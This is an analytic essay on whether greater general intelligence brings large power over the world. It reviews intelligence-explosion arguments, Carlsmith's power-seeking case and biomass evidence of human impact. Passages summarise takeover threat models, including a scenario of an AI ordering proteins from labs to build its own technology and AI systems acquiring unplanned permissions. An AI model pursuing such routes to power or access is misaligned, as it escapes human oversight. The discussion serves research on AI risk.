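# Does general intelligence have large causal effects on the world? The evidence

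## The claim and the kinds of evidence that bear on it

If a person, species, society or computer program became more intelligent and its starting circumstances stayed the same, how much more could it change the world? General intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to learn, reason and plan across many kinds of problem. Much writing about the future of AI assumes that more of it brings much more power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls intelligent agency "an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world". Arguments for an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which machines produce ever more capable successors, matter in large part because of the same assumption.

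The claim that general intelligence has large effects on the world can seem obvious, because humans built Tokyo and chimpanzees did not, or doubtful, because plenty of very clever people change very little. Neither observation settles much until it is clear what "intelligence" means and what is being compared.

### Three meanings of "intelligence"

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when one test involves words and another involves shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman summarised this pattern with a single statistical factor, *g*. Researchers estimate a person's *g* from their scores on varied tasks, such as those in an IQ test.

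*g* measures differences between people. Test-makers set the average IQ at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average of the comparison group. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that such a score only describes performance relative to other people. Because the scale has no meaningful zero, an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times an IQ of 100, and no score corresponds to being "twice as intelligent" as a human.

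The tests also omit some abilities. Pavese, in *Intelligence Socialism*, notes that the standard batteries have never included manual dexterity or motor coordination, although people use their hands for much of what they do to the world. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares *g* with physical fitness. Scores for sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor from them. That factor would describe how well people do the things human bodies can do, but even a very fit person could not function on the surface of Venus.

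Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit machines as well as people. Certain features recur in the many definitions they gathered for *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): an agent (anything that perceives and acts) deals with an environment, it has some goal, and it can adapt when the goal or the environment changes. They combined these into the goal-achievement definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to reach its goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

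Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a set of computable rules that turn the agent's actions into observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers all such environments, and each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one environment with a small weight and the machine can do nothing in the others. Nobody can compute K exactly, and according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. It is more useful for stating what "more intelligent" could mean than for measuring intelligence.

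Chollet objects to judging intelligence by performance, because developers can raise a system's performance without making it more intelligent. Given unlimited examples, a system that is little more than a lookup table could master any video game by storing a good response to every situation, but it would be useless at the next game. He defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. If two systems have similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have prepared for, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the third of the puzzle benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's proposal, measures this by counting how many actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment on its first attempt, compared with a human. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a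 benchmark of this kind may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

A system can do well on one of these three measures and poorly on another. With vast training, for example, it might achieve many goals but still learn slowly. The meaning of "intelligence" can also change partway through an argument without anyone noticing. Häggström (2021) discusses Müller and Cannon's objection that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence, roughly skill at choosing means to given ends, in another.

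### What counts as an effect

A causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known modern account of this view of causation in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains two of its conditions that are important here.

The comparison normally keeps the past as it was until the moment of the change. For example, when we ask what a more intelligent general would have achieved, we replace the general but keep the army, the weather and the enemy the same. We don't imagine the different history that might have produced such a person.

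The other condition is that cause and effect must be distinct. If you had not said "Hello", you would not have said it loudly, but saying "Hello" did not cause you to say it loudly. This condition is a problem for the goal-achievement definition. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, so "more intelligent agents are better at achieving their goals" is close to true by definition, and no observation of apes or conquistadors could count against it.

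The circularity is only partial. Their measure averages over all computable environments, and we live in one. Some environments, they note, give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so extra intelligence changes nothing there. They also count *expected* success. In one of their examples, a stranger repeatedly offers you a ten-dollar note if you say "yes", and on the thirteenth round he will shoot you for saying it. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, given what you know. So it remains an open question how much an agent that does well on average would change in our world. Carlsmith avoids the circularity by using "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities, including planning, learning and communicating, and says explicitly that he does not mean "achieving objectives". That seems the better choice for a causal question.

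Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, puts a quantity on the idea of making a difference. Slightly simplified, the effect of a cause C on an outcome E is

E(C, W) − E(C₀, W)

where W stands for the background conditions and C₀ for the baseline, the level of the cause that C replaces. Both matter. A struck match lights only if there is oxygen, and kicking a ball makes one difference compared with leaving it alone and another compared with throwing it.

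People often confuse two effects of intelligence that have different baselines. The *total effect* is the difference between having intelligence and having none. The *further effect* is the difference between one level and a higher one. Suppose a village harvests nothing if its farmers cannot plan at all, 90 tonnes if they have ordinary ability, and 95 if they are far cleverer, because land and rain then limit the harvest. The total effect of ordinary ability is 90 tonnes, and the further effect of greater ability is 5. With another crop, the total effect might be 10 tonnes and the further effect 1,000. We therefore can't infer the size of the further effect from a large total effect, and the further effect may depend on the starting level. For example, Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice.

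"What would have happened otherwise" also has to account for anyone who would have stepped in. In an example Northcott discusses, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty while Watson stands by, ready to fire if Holmes does not. Holmes's shot makes a large difference compared with nobody shooting. But if Holmes had not fired, Watson would have, so Moriarty would have died either way. Similarly, if an inventor has a rival one month behind, the rival would have produced the invention a month later anyway.

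Finally, a large effect need not be an intended one. Legg and Hutter remark that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Bacteria have enormous effects, but they lack *directed control*, which means bringing about outcomes one aims at. People dug the Bingham Canyon Mine in Utah on purpose, whereas the pollution from a mine is an effect that nobody wanted. Carlsmith draws a similar line between a nuclear leak, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread, and an agent that works against the people trying to contain it. To support the claim that intelligence brings power, evidence has to show directed control, which requires knowing something about what the agent was aiming for and not only how much changed.

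### Share of variation and size of effect

Much of the evidence on people and societies is about what percentage of the variation in an outcome, such as income or output, a factor "explains". A factor that explains a small percentage of the variation can still have a large effect.

Imagine a world in which a person's results follow a simple rule:

outcome = intelligence × knowledge

In this population, intelligence ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and knowledge from 1 to 10. No one in the population matches the last row of the table.

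| | Knowledge 1 | Knowledge 5.5 | Knowledge 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 9 |
| Intelligence 1.0 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Intelligence 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.05 | 11 |
| Intelligence 2.0 | 2 | 11 | 20 |

If both quantities vary evenly across their ranges and independently of each other, differences in knowledge account for about 98% of the variance in outcomes (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Differences in intelligence account for about 1.5%, and the small remainder comes from the two in combination. People barely differ in intelligence, so a researcher in this world would correctly report that it explains almost none of the differences in their outcomes. But doubling anyone's intelligence would still double their outcome, just as doubling their knowledge would.

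A factor can account for little variation because its effect is weak or because it hardly varies in the population, and the percentage of variation it explains doesn't show which. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1974, reprinted 2006), made this point about genes. The percentage can also differ between populations. In Northcott's hypothetical cornfield, the choice of fertiliser changes plant height by 60 cm and the choice of strain by only 10 cm, so fertiliser looks like the stronger cause. If the farmer had picked three nearly identical fertilisers and three very different strains, the ranking could have flipped with no change in the biology.

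The question of how much of one person's outcome is "due to" intelligence has no answer either. Lewontin points out that when two men each lay bricks, we can count the bricks each has laid, but when one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. The same problem arises when two causes multiply. If either is zero, the outcome is zero, so the outcome can't be divided into a share for each.

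But the example does not show that intelligence has large effects in the real world. We know that doubling intelligence doubles the outcome only because we wrote the rule. Suppose the benefits of intelligence stopped at 1.1, so that a mind at 2.0 did no better than one at 1.1. Every observation in the existing population would be the same. Data from a narrow range therefore cannot show whether the effect beyond that range is large or small.

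### Tools and institutions as rivals or as routes

Humans with tractors, courts and vaccines can do more than humans without them. Whether this counts for or against the power of intelligence depends on whether such tools and institutions are effects of intelligence or separate causes.

A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither affects the other. Good institutions might be one, since a well-run state may raise its citizens' test scores through decent schools and their incomes through roads and honest courts. Scores and incomes would then rise together even if intelligence had no effect on income. To find the effect of intelligence, a researcher has to compare people who live under similar institutions.

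A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. If more intelligent people invent better ploughs, and better ploughs produce bigger harvests, then plough quality is a mediator between intelligence and harvests. A researcher who compared only people with identical ploughs would exclude this effect and might conclude that intelligence contributes nothing to harvests.

The same tool can be a result of intelligence at one date and a starting circumstance at a later one. Schools that one generation was clever enough to design become part of the circumstances in which the next grows up. The phrase "starting circumstances stayed the same" gives a rough rule that whatever was in place before the change in intelligence is held constant, while everything that results from the change can vary.

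Intelligence may also need inherited tools to have much effect, as a match needs oxygen to light. Carlsmith allows that in many places a chimpanzee would probably do better than a lone human with no help or education. If so, human brains get much of their power from cumulative culture, the knowledge, tools and institutions that generations build up beyond what one person could invent. The effect of intelligence could still be large, but it would depend heavily on W, the background in Northcott's formula. A newcomer with access to the same libraries and factories would start with a very different background than an early human did.

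### Four comparisons

Nobody can rerun history with cleverer humans in it, so the evidence has to come from comparing things that already differ in intelligence.

Comparisons between species involve the largest differences in intelligence, but they are also the least controlled, because humans differ from other apes in their hands, speech and group size as well as in how they think.

People's bodies and surroundings are far more alike, and there are good tests of human intelligence. But, as in the worked example, the human range may be too narrow to show what a mind well outside it could do.

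Societies differ enormously in what they can do, and comparing them covers outcomes large enough to bear on the claim, including wealth, technology and conquest. But causation may be circular, because rich countries can buy more schooling, schooling may raise test scores, and whatever raises scores may make countries richer still.

Comparisons of AI systems come closest to an experiment, since a researcher can give an older and a newer model the same task, tools and amount of time. Chollet's objection applies fully here. The newer model may do better because its developers trained it on more problems of that type. The comparison would then measure the effect of skill gained from that training, which might not carry over to a problem that nobody prepared the model for.

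## What intelligence-explosion arguments need intelligence to do

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind.

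Three premises support the intelligence-explosion argument and the importance people attach to it. The *human-level premise* is that machines can become more intelligent than humans. The *feedback premise* is that greater intelligence speeds up further gains in intelligence. The *power premise* is that greater intelligence brings much greater power over the world.

An intelligence explosion requires only the human-level and feedback premises. The power premise is why anyone outside computer science would care about one. Good evidently accepted the power premise, since he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

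### Evidence for power is not evidence for feedback

If historians proved that intelligence explains why humans have farms, cities and spacecraft, that would be excellent evidence for the power premise. It would tell us very little about feedback, because human brains stayed much the same throughout, and a species could be very powerful yet unable to build a mind better than its own. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that people benefited from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their neurons run. He takes this as a reason to expect faster growth from a machine that can do all three, but it also means that human history contains no record of how hard those improvements are.

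Feedback can also occur without power. A program could get better and better at writing programs like itself without getting any better at curing diseases or winning wars.

### Chalmers on feedback

The philosopher David Chalmers worked out the feedback premise in the most detail in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds that human by at least as much as the human exceeds a mouse. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, its extra intelligence may let it build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin. If each successor does the same, enough steps lead to AI++.

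The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

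Percentages like these make sense only if "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning, which it doesn't on the IQ scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about who is more intelligent than whom. This is reasonable, but it leaves the thesis hard to test.

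His better answer is to drop the word "intelligence" altogether. All the argument requires is some capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself. Write G′ for the most G that a system could give to anything it builds. G is self-amplifying if we can build something with more G than we have and if, for any two systems a and b in the line of successors with G(a) > G(b),

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

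G then grows without limit unless something intervenes. But we usually care about some other capacity H, such as Chalmers's examples of the capacity to do science, create weapons, take over the world or be happy. He requires only that G "loosely tracks" H, which means that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, 73 generations are enough when G grows by 10% in each.

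But loose tracking is a very weak condition. Suppose H is the base-10 logarithm of G. The condition holds, because a logarithm has no upper limit, but raising H from 1 to 100 means raising G from 10 to 10¹⁰⁰. That takes about 2,400 successive increases of 10%, and some physical limit would presumably stop the process long before then. So programming ability could explode while the ability to do science, or to win wars, rose only a little.

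Chalmers calls the correlation between capacities "a substantive open question" and suspects that it will be strong enough to make an explosion interesting. His main evidence that small differences in ability have large results is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says the two differ modestly in design ability, but Turing produces a computer and the average person produces nothing of importance. This measures Turing's effect against a world without computers, but the German engineer Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer running in 1941, so computers would probably have existed without Turing. Chalmers offers very little argument for the power premise. He states that AI++ would have an enormous impact on the world and moves on to what people should do about it.

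In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responds to 26 commentaries and says he was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis. He also reports a parody that a teacher put to him at Berkeley. If we could train a "superteacher", better than any current teacher at every part of teaching, it could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. It isn't clear that we know how to train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the brain would probably shrink the gains. Designing AI may differ from teaching in all these respects, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish that an intelligence explosion would follow.

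In a thought experiment about power, the reply also argues that even if human brains were close to the best possible design, a fast enough machine could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. That is plausible for the calculations, but much of the project consisted of building enormous plants to separate uranium and make plutonium. Those plants would still have taken time to build even if a machine had finished the physics in a second.

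### Returns on reinvestment

In Yudkowsky's account, an AI can use its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. He calls the yield from this feedback *returns on cognitive reinvestment*.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that arrived late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return can therefore give a slow rise or an explosion, depending on how long each cycle takes. An AI's cycle is slow if it has to wait for a new chip factory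 and fast if it rewrites its own software.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- In a "fizzle", returns are logarithmic, because an AI soon exhausts the easy improvements and the rest require exponentially more searching. With natural logarithms, a million units of work buy about 14 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 14 adds about a hundred-thousandth of a unit.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has roughly been for the world economy. AI systems gradually take over more of the work, no single system matters much, and growth speeds up for everyone. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.
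- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the cycle is fast.

He bases his argument for the explosion on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to improve. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns the difficulty natural selection faced, which may differ from the difficulty an engineer faces.

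His explosion scenario then moves directly from the AI improving itself to the AI gaining power. Once the AI has used up the quick improvements to itself, it is clever enough to predict the structure of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, and soon has its own advanced technology. Each step depends on how far thinking can replace equipment and trial and error, and returns on cognitive reinvestment have no bearing on whether the proteins would work. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, and the rest of the scenario has not followed, although those systems were specialised tools and prediction is only the first step.

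Other defenders combine the premises in similar ways. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that an AI better than humans at designing AI would have reason to improve itself whatever its goals, since a more capable system is more likely to achieve them. In discussing the consequences, they compare humanity's position to that of apes watching humans invent farming, writing and guns. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the speed of an explosion as the effort and skill applied to improving the machine, divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the machine supplies most of the effort and the difficulty does not rise too fast, improvement accelerates.

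### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The strength of these growth claims depends on the kind of growth they involve. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude.

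Even exponential growth can be too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years at one doubling every two years. Most accounts of the explosion therefore assume *hyperbolic* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date. In the model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Real quantities sometimes follow such a curve for a while. In a well-known 1960 model, the hyperbolic curve fitted to world population reaches infinity by 2026. The population is about 8 billion, and the forecasts Thorstad cites have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

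Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Claims this unusual need correspondingly strong evidence. Good ideas tend to become harder to find. A process speeds up only as far as its bottlenecks allow. Physics limits how small and fast computing hardware can become. Huge increases in computing power have produced far smaller increases in intelligence. Thorstad argues that together these reasons put the burden of proof on those who defend the idea, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has met it. He does not claim that an explosion is impossible.

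Defenders can reply that an explosion need not go on forever. Chalmers's argument requires proportional gains only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. They can also reply that falling returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion, because machines would supply more and more of the research. Suppose each doubling of machine ability takes twice as much research as the last. If a doubling of ability also quadruples the research that machines do in a year, the next doubling takes half as long, and growth accelerates. If it only doubles the research, every doubling takes equally long. If it raises the research by half, each doubling takes a third longer, and growth slows. The outcome depends on whether the research machines do grows faster than the research each doubling requires, and evidence that ideas get harder to find tells us only about the second rate.

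Thorstad seems right that nobody has shown the favourable case to be likely. But his argument doesn't bear on the power premise. A machine somewhat more intelligent than any human might still have very large effects on the world even if it never improved again, or it might not.

### Carlsmith's argument, which needs little feedback

Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on recursive self-improvement and on scenarios in which one actor dominates the world. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power would do for them.

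The argument depends very little on the word "intelligence". Carlsmith invites anyone who dislikes the word to substitute his list of abilities. The list has many dimensions, but he doesn't think that rules out comparisons, since a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

Because the argument relies so little on feedback, it depends much more on the power premise. Choosing tasks that bring power partly assumes the answer, since a machine that excels at them has some route to power by definition. This leaves open how much more power the machine would gain by doing those tasks better than the best human. If the best human general already wins most of his battles, for example, a better general could add only the remaining victories.

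The most powerful human actors are countries, companies and other groups equipped with technology. Carlsmith also acknowledges that his picture might mislead about the roles of individuals and groups, and about the role of intelligence compared with culture, technology and trade. He replies that artificial agents can form groups and use technology too. That seems fair, but it means a machine's power depends on what it can join or build, as well as on how well it thinks.

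### Is the power premise true by definition?

Like the goal-achievement definition, the one in Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* introduces circularity. It describes the power of a mind as the ability to hit small targets in a large search space. The space may consist of possible designs. For example, only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a car's parts give you something you can travel in, and an inventor can find one of them on paper. The space may also consist of possible futures, where the target is a future the agent prefers. Hitting that target just means getting what you want, so a mind that is better at it has more power by definition.

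Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a similar feature. It describes intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. We can score predictions without asking who got what they wanted, but successful steering is already a form of power.

No choice of definition gets rid of the need for evidence, but the definition does determine which premise needs it.

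| If "more intelligent" means | Can machines pass the human level? | Does passing it bring much more power? |
|---|---|---|
| scoring higher on tests | Test results can show this | Needs evidence |
| having more of Carlsmith's list of abilities | Testable in part, one ability at a time | Needs evidence |
| achieving goals in more environments | Needs evidence, including about goals that people would resist | Nearly true by definition |

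The argument goes wrong when someone proves the human-level premise with test results, then treats the power premise as obvious by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Measuring the inputs avoids this problem, because computing power, processing speed and the choice of algorithm are distinct from what the machine goes on to do. We can ask how changing any one of them affects a machine's results without first defining intelligence. Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment are most useful when read this way.

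A related objection is that the argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI may arrive and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*). They argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, which includes every human cognitive ability, while the second requires merely instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the two premises don't jointly support the argument's conclusion.

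A standard example is a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Müller and Cannon think a machine with superhuman general intelligence would also be superhuman at ethics, so it could reflect on its goal, see that paperclips are not worth killing for, and stop. They accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't attribute that danger to superintelligence.

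Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Every part of intelligence he can think of would serve some goal. The paperclip machine can consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it can only judge the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep the goal it has. It could also work out that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, but it would not care.

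Häggström admits an exception. The machine would change its behaviour if objective moral truths exist, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but he concedes that his defence is slightly circular because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals.

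His reply removes the inconsistency, but the exchange is mostly about what goals a superintelligent machine would have and hardly covers how much it could do. Häggström reads "superintelligent" as "superbly good at achieving its goals", which places the argument in the bottom row of the table. Such a machine would certainly be hard to control. But the argument needs evidence that anyone can build a machine that good at achieving its goals in a world full of people with different goals.

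### Bodies, tools and everyone else

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet says that intelligence-explosion arguments credit the brain alone with abilities that also depend on its body and surroundings. He calls intelligence "situational". A human brain placed in an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not keep the animal alive for long. Humans do remarkable things, he argues, because their brains come with human bodies, a human upbringing and a civilisation that stores most of their problem-solving ability in books, tools and institutions. If only the brain improved, its surroundings would limit what it could do. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have exceptional effects on the world, although this evidence covers only the human range of intelligence.

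Yudkowsky replied the same year that a mind only needs to suit the world we live in, not every imaginable environment, and that this world is full of regularities a good learner can use repeatedly. Brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers turned out to be able to build rockets. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the board game Go after days of playing against itself. Go is a favourable example because the program could generate all the experience it needed inside a computer, which is not possible in medicine or politics.

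Chalmers had already answered similar objections in his reply to the commentators. If bodies and culture matter, AI developers can give a machine a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. A present-day AI also starts out trained on much of the human written record. Its surroundings may still limit it, but how much has to be judged case by case.

The writer Magnus Vinding makes a version of this objection that is harder to answer in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. Muehlhauser and Salamon describe a moment when machines take over the design of smarter machines. Vinding thinks there may be no such moment, since machines already do much of the work of improving machines. The ability to make a better computer is spread across chip designers, mining companies, toolmakers, software and many others, and no individual has all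 of it. An AI that was better than any human engineer would still be far less capable than that whole network, which it would have to outdo to improve without human help.

The best answer to Vinding is that an AI could speed up the network without replacing it, by taking over the slowest part, and that many copies of it could fill many roles at once. The size of the speedup depends on what the slowest part is. If thinking takes up 80% of the time needed to develop a better chip, machines that reduce the thinking time to zero make the work go five times as fast. If thinking takes up 20%, even eliminating it makes the work go only 1.25 times as fast.

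### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose that people stop arguing about intelligence and instead separate capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is the ability to change the environment. People today are biologically much like people of ten thousand years ago, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. An AI that picks shares very well has no effect on any market until someone gives it a trading account.

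Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that societies can limit the power of AI systems even as their capability rises, by restricting what the systems may do without approval and by monitoring what they do. They also doubt that AI will far exceed human ability at certain important tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion.

Critics doubt that an AI system's capabilities and its access will stay separate. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes both that human ability is close to a ceiling and that control alone would be enough to keep advanced AI safe. Companies and governments have ordinary reasons to grant access, because an assistant that has to ask permission for everything is less useful. A system that is good at breaking into computers, earning money or persuading people can also obtain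 permissions that nobody planned to give it.

The distinction is still useful for the causal question because it separates the supposed cause from the effect, but it does not show that the causal link between them is weak. In late 2025, members of the two camps published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became far more general and capable than the systems of that time, and that such "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future.

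## Human effects on ecosystems

The usual evidence that intelligence brings power is the effect that humans, an unusually intelligent species, have had on other life on Earth. Humans make up only about 0.01% of the mass of living things, yet they have cleared forests, replaced wild herds with cattle and changed the climate. Whether intelligence explains these changes depends on how large they are, when they happened and how many of them people intended.

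### Weighing living things

Ecologists compare groups as different as whales and bacteria by their *biomass*, the total mass of a group's living members. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of every major group. It counts only carbon, because some organisms contain much more water than others.

| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon |
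|---|---|
| All life | 550 |
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Termites (many species) | 0.05 |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 0.05 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

People and their livestock therefore outweigh all wild mammals more than twenty times over.

Researchers estimate mass differently for each group. For trees, governments survey their forests and satellites measure tree height, and researchers use field measurements to convert both into mass. For bacteria in the sea, researchers count the cells in water samples from different depths, then multiply by the volume of water at each depth and by the carbon in a typical cell. The true figure is probably within a factor of 1.2 of the estimate for plants, 5 for animals and 10 for bacteria.

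*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimated the total living weight, including water, of livestock at 630 million tonnes and of humans at 390 million. It put wild marine mammals at about 40 million tonnes (95% range 20 to 80 million) and wild land mammals at about 20 million (13 to 38 million), or roughly 3 kg of wild land mammal for each person alive. The land estimate used population figures for 392 species, about 6% of the total according to Scientific American, and a statistical model to infer the rest.

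The two studies agree well. Carbon makes up roughly 15% of a mammal's living weight, so 20 million tonnes of wild land mammals contain about 3 million tonnes of carbon, matching Bar-On and colleagues' estimate. But the teams share members, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In *Total population reports are ill-suited for global biomass estimation of wild animals*, Santini, Berzaghi and Bénitez-López (2024) objected that the population figures came from inconsistent methods and that the stated uncertainty was too small. They proposed multiplying each species' density, measured at particular sites, by the size of its range, which gave a biomass of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that researchers tend to study animals where they are plentiful, so the densities are too high. By the proposed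 method, eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia by twenty to one.

Greenspoon and colleagues also say that the total across many species is more reliable than the separate estimates. That is true if some counts are too high and others too low, but not if surveys tend to miss animals everywhere. The dispute hardly matters for this report's question, because even 55 million tonnes is less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

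Past biomass is much harder to estimate. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals contained about 0.02 billion tonnes of carbon before the large extinctions of the last 50,000 years and contain 0.003 billion now. The earlier number comes from a single 2008 estimate, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the media and environmental groups have largely ignored its uncertainty. Our World in Data gives a baseline of 90 million tonnes of land mammals 10,000 years ago, whereas *Circling the drain* gives 300 million tonnes of vertebrates 11,000 years ago, excluding birds, amphibians and seals. Reptiles probably weigh far too little to explain the difference. Wild land mammals now weigh 20 million tonnes, so they have declined by 78% if the lower baseline is right and by about 93% if the higher one is.

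### Concrete, land and movement

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) compares the mass of all living things with that of all the solid objects people have made and still use. Most of this human-made mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. The data came from *material flow accounts*, which track the materials that economies take in and throw away. In 1900 human-made mass was about 35 billion tonnes, or 3% of the dry weight of life. It then doubled roughly every 20 years, and the researchers estimated that it would overtake the dry weight of life, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. People now produce, on average, more than their own body weight in human-made mass each week.

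The crossover moves to about 2037 if the weight of living things includes their water, or to about 2013 if human-made mass includes demolished buildings and other waste. Neither estimate counts the soil and rock that miners and builders dig up and leave unused. Elhacham and colleagues describe the crossover as symbolic, and it doesn't mark any particular change in ecosystems.

Estimates of how much land people have altered vary even more. *Holistic understanding of contemporary ecosystems requires integration of data* gives a conservative figure of 29% of the land surface, while *Circling the drain* gives 70% of the land that plants could occupy. The second figure excludes places such as ice sheets, but most of the difference presumably comes from how "altered" is defined. Definitions all include wheat fields but differ on whether to include lightly grazed hillsides. Researchers agree more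 that the total mass of land plants has roughly halved since farming began.

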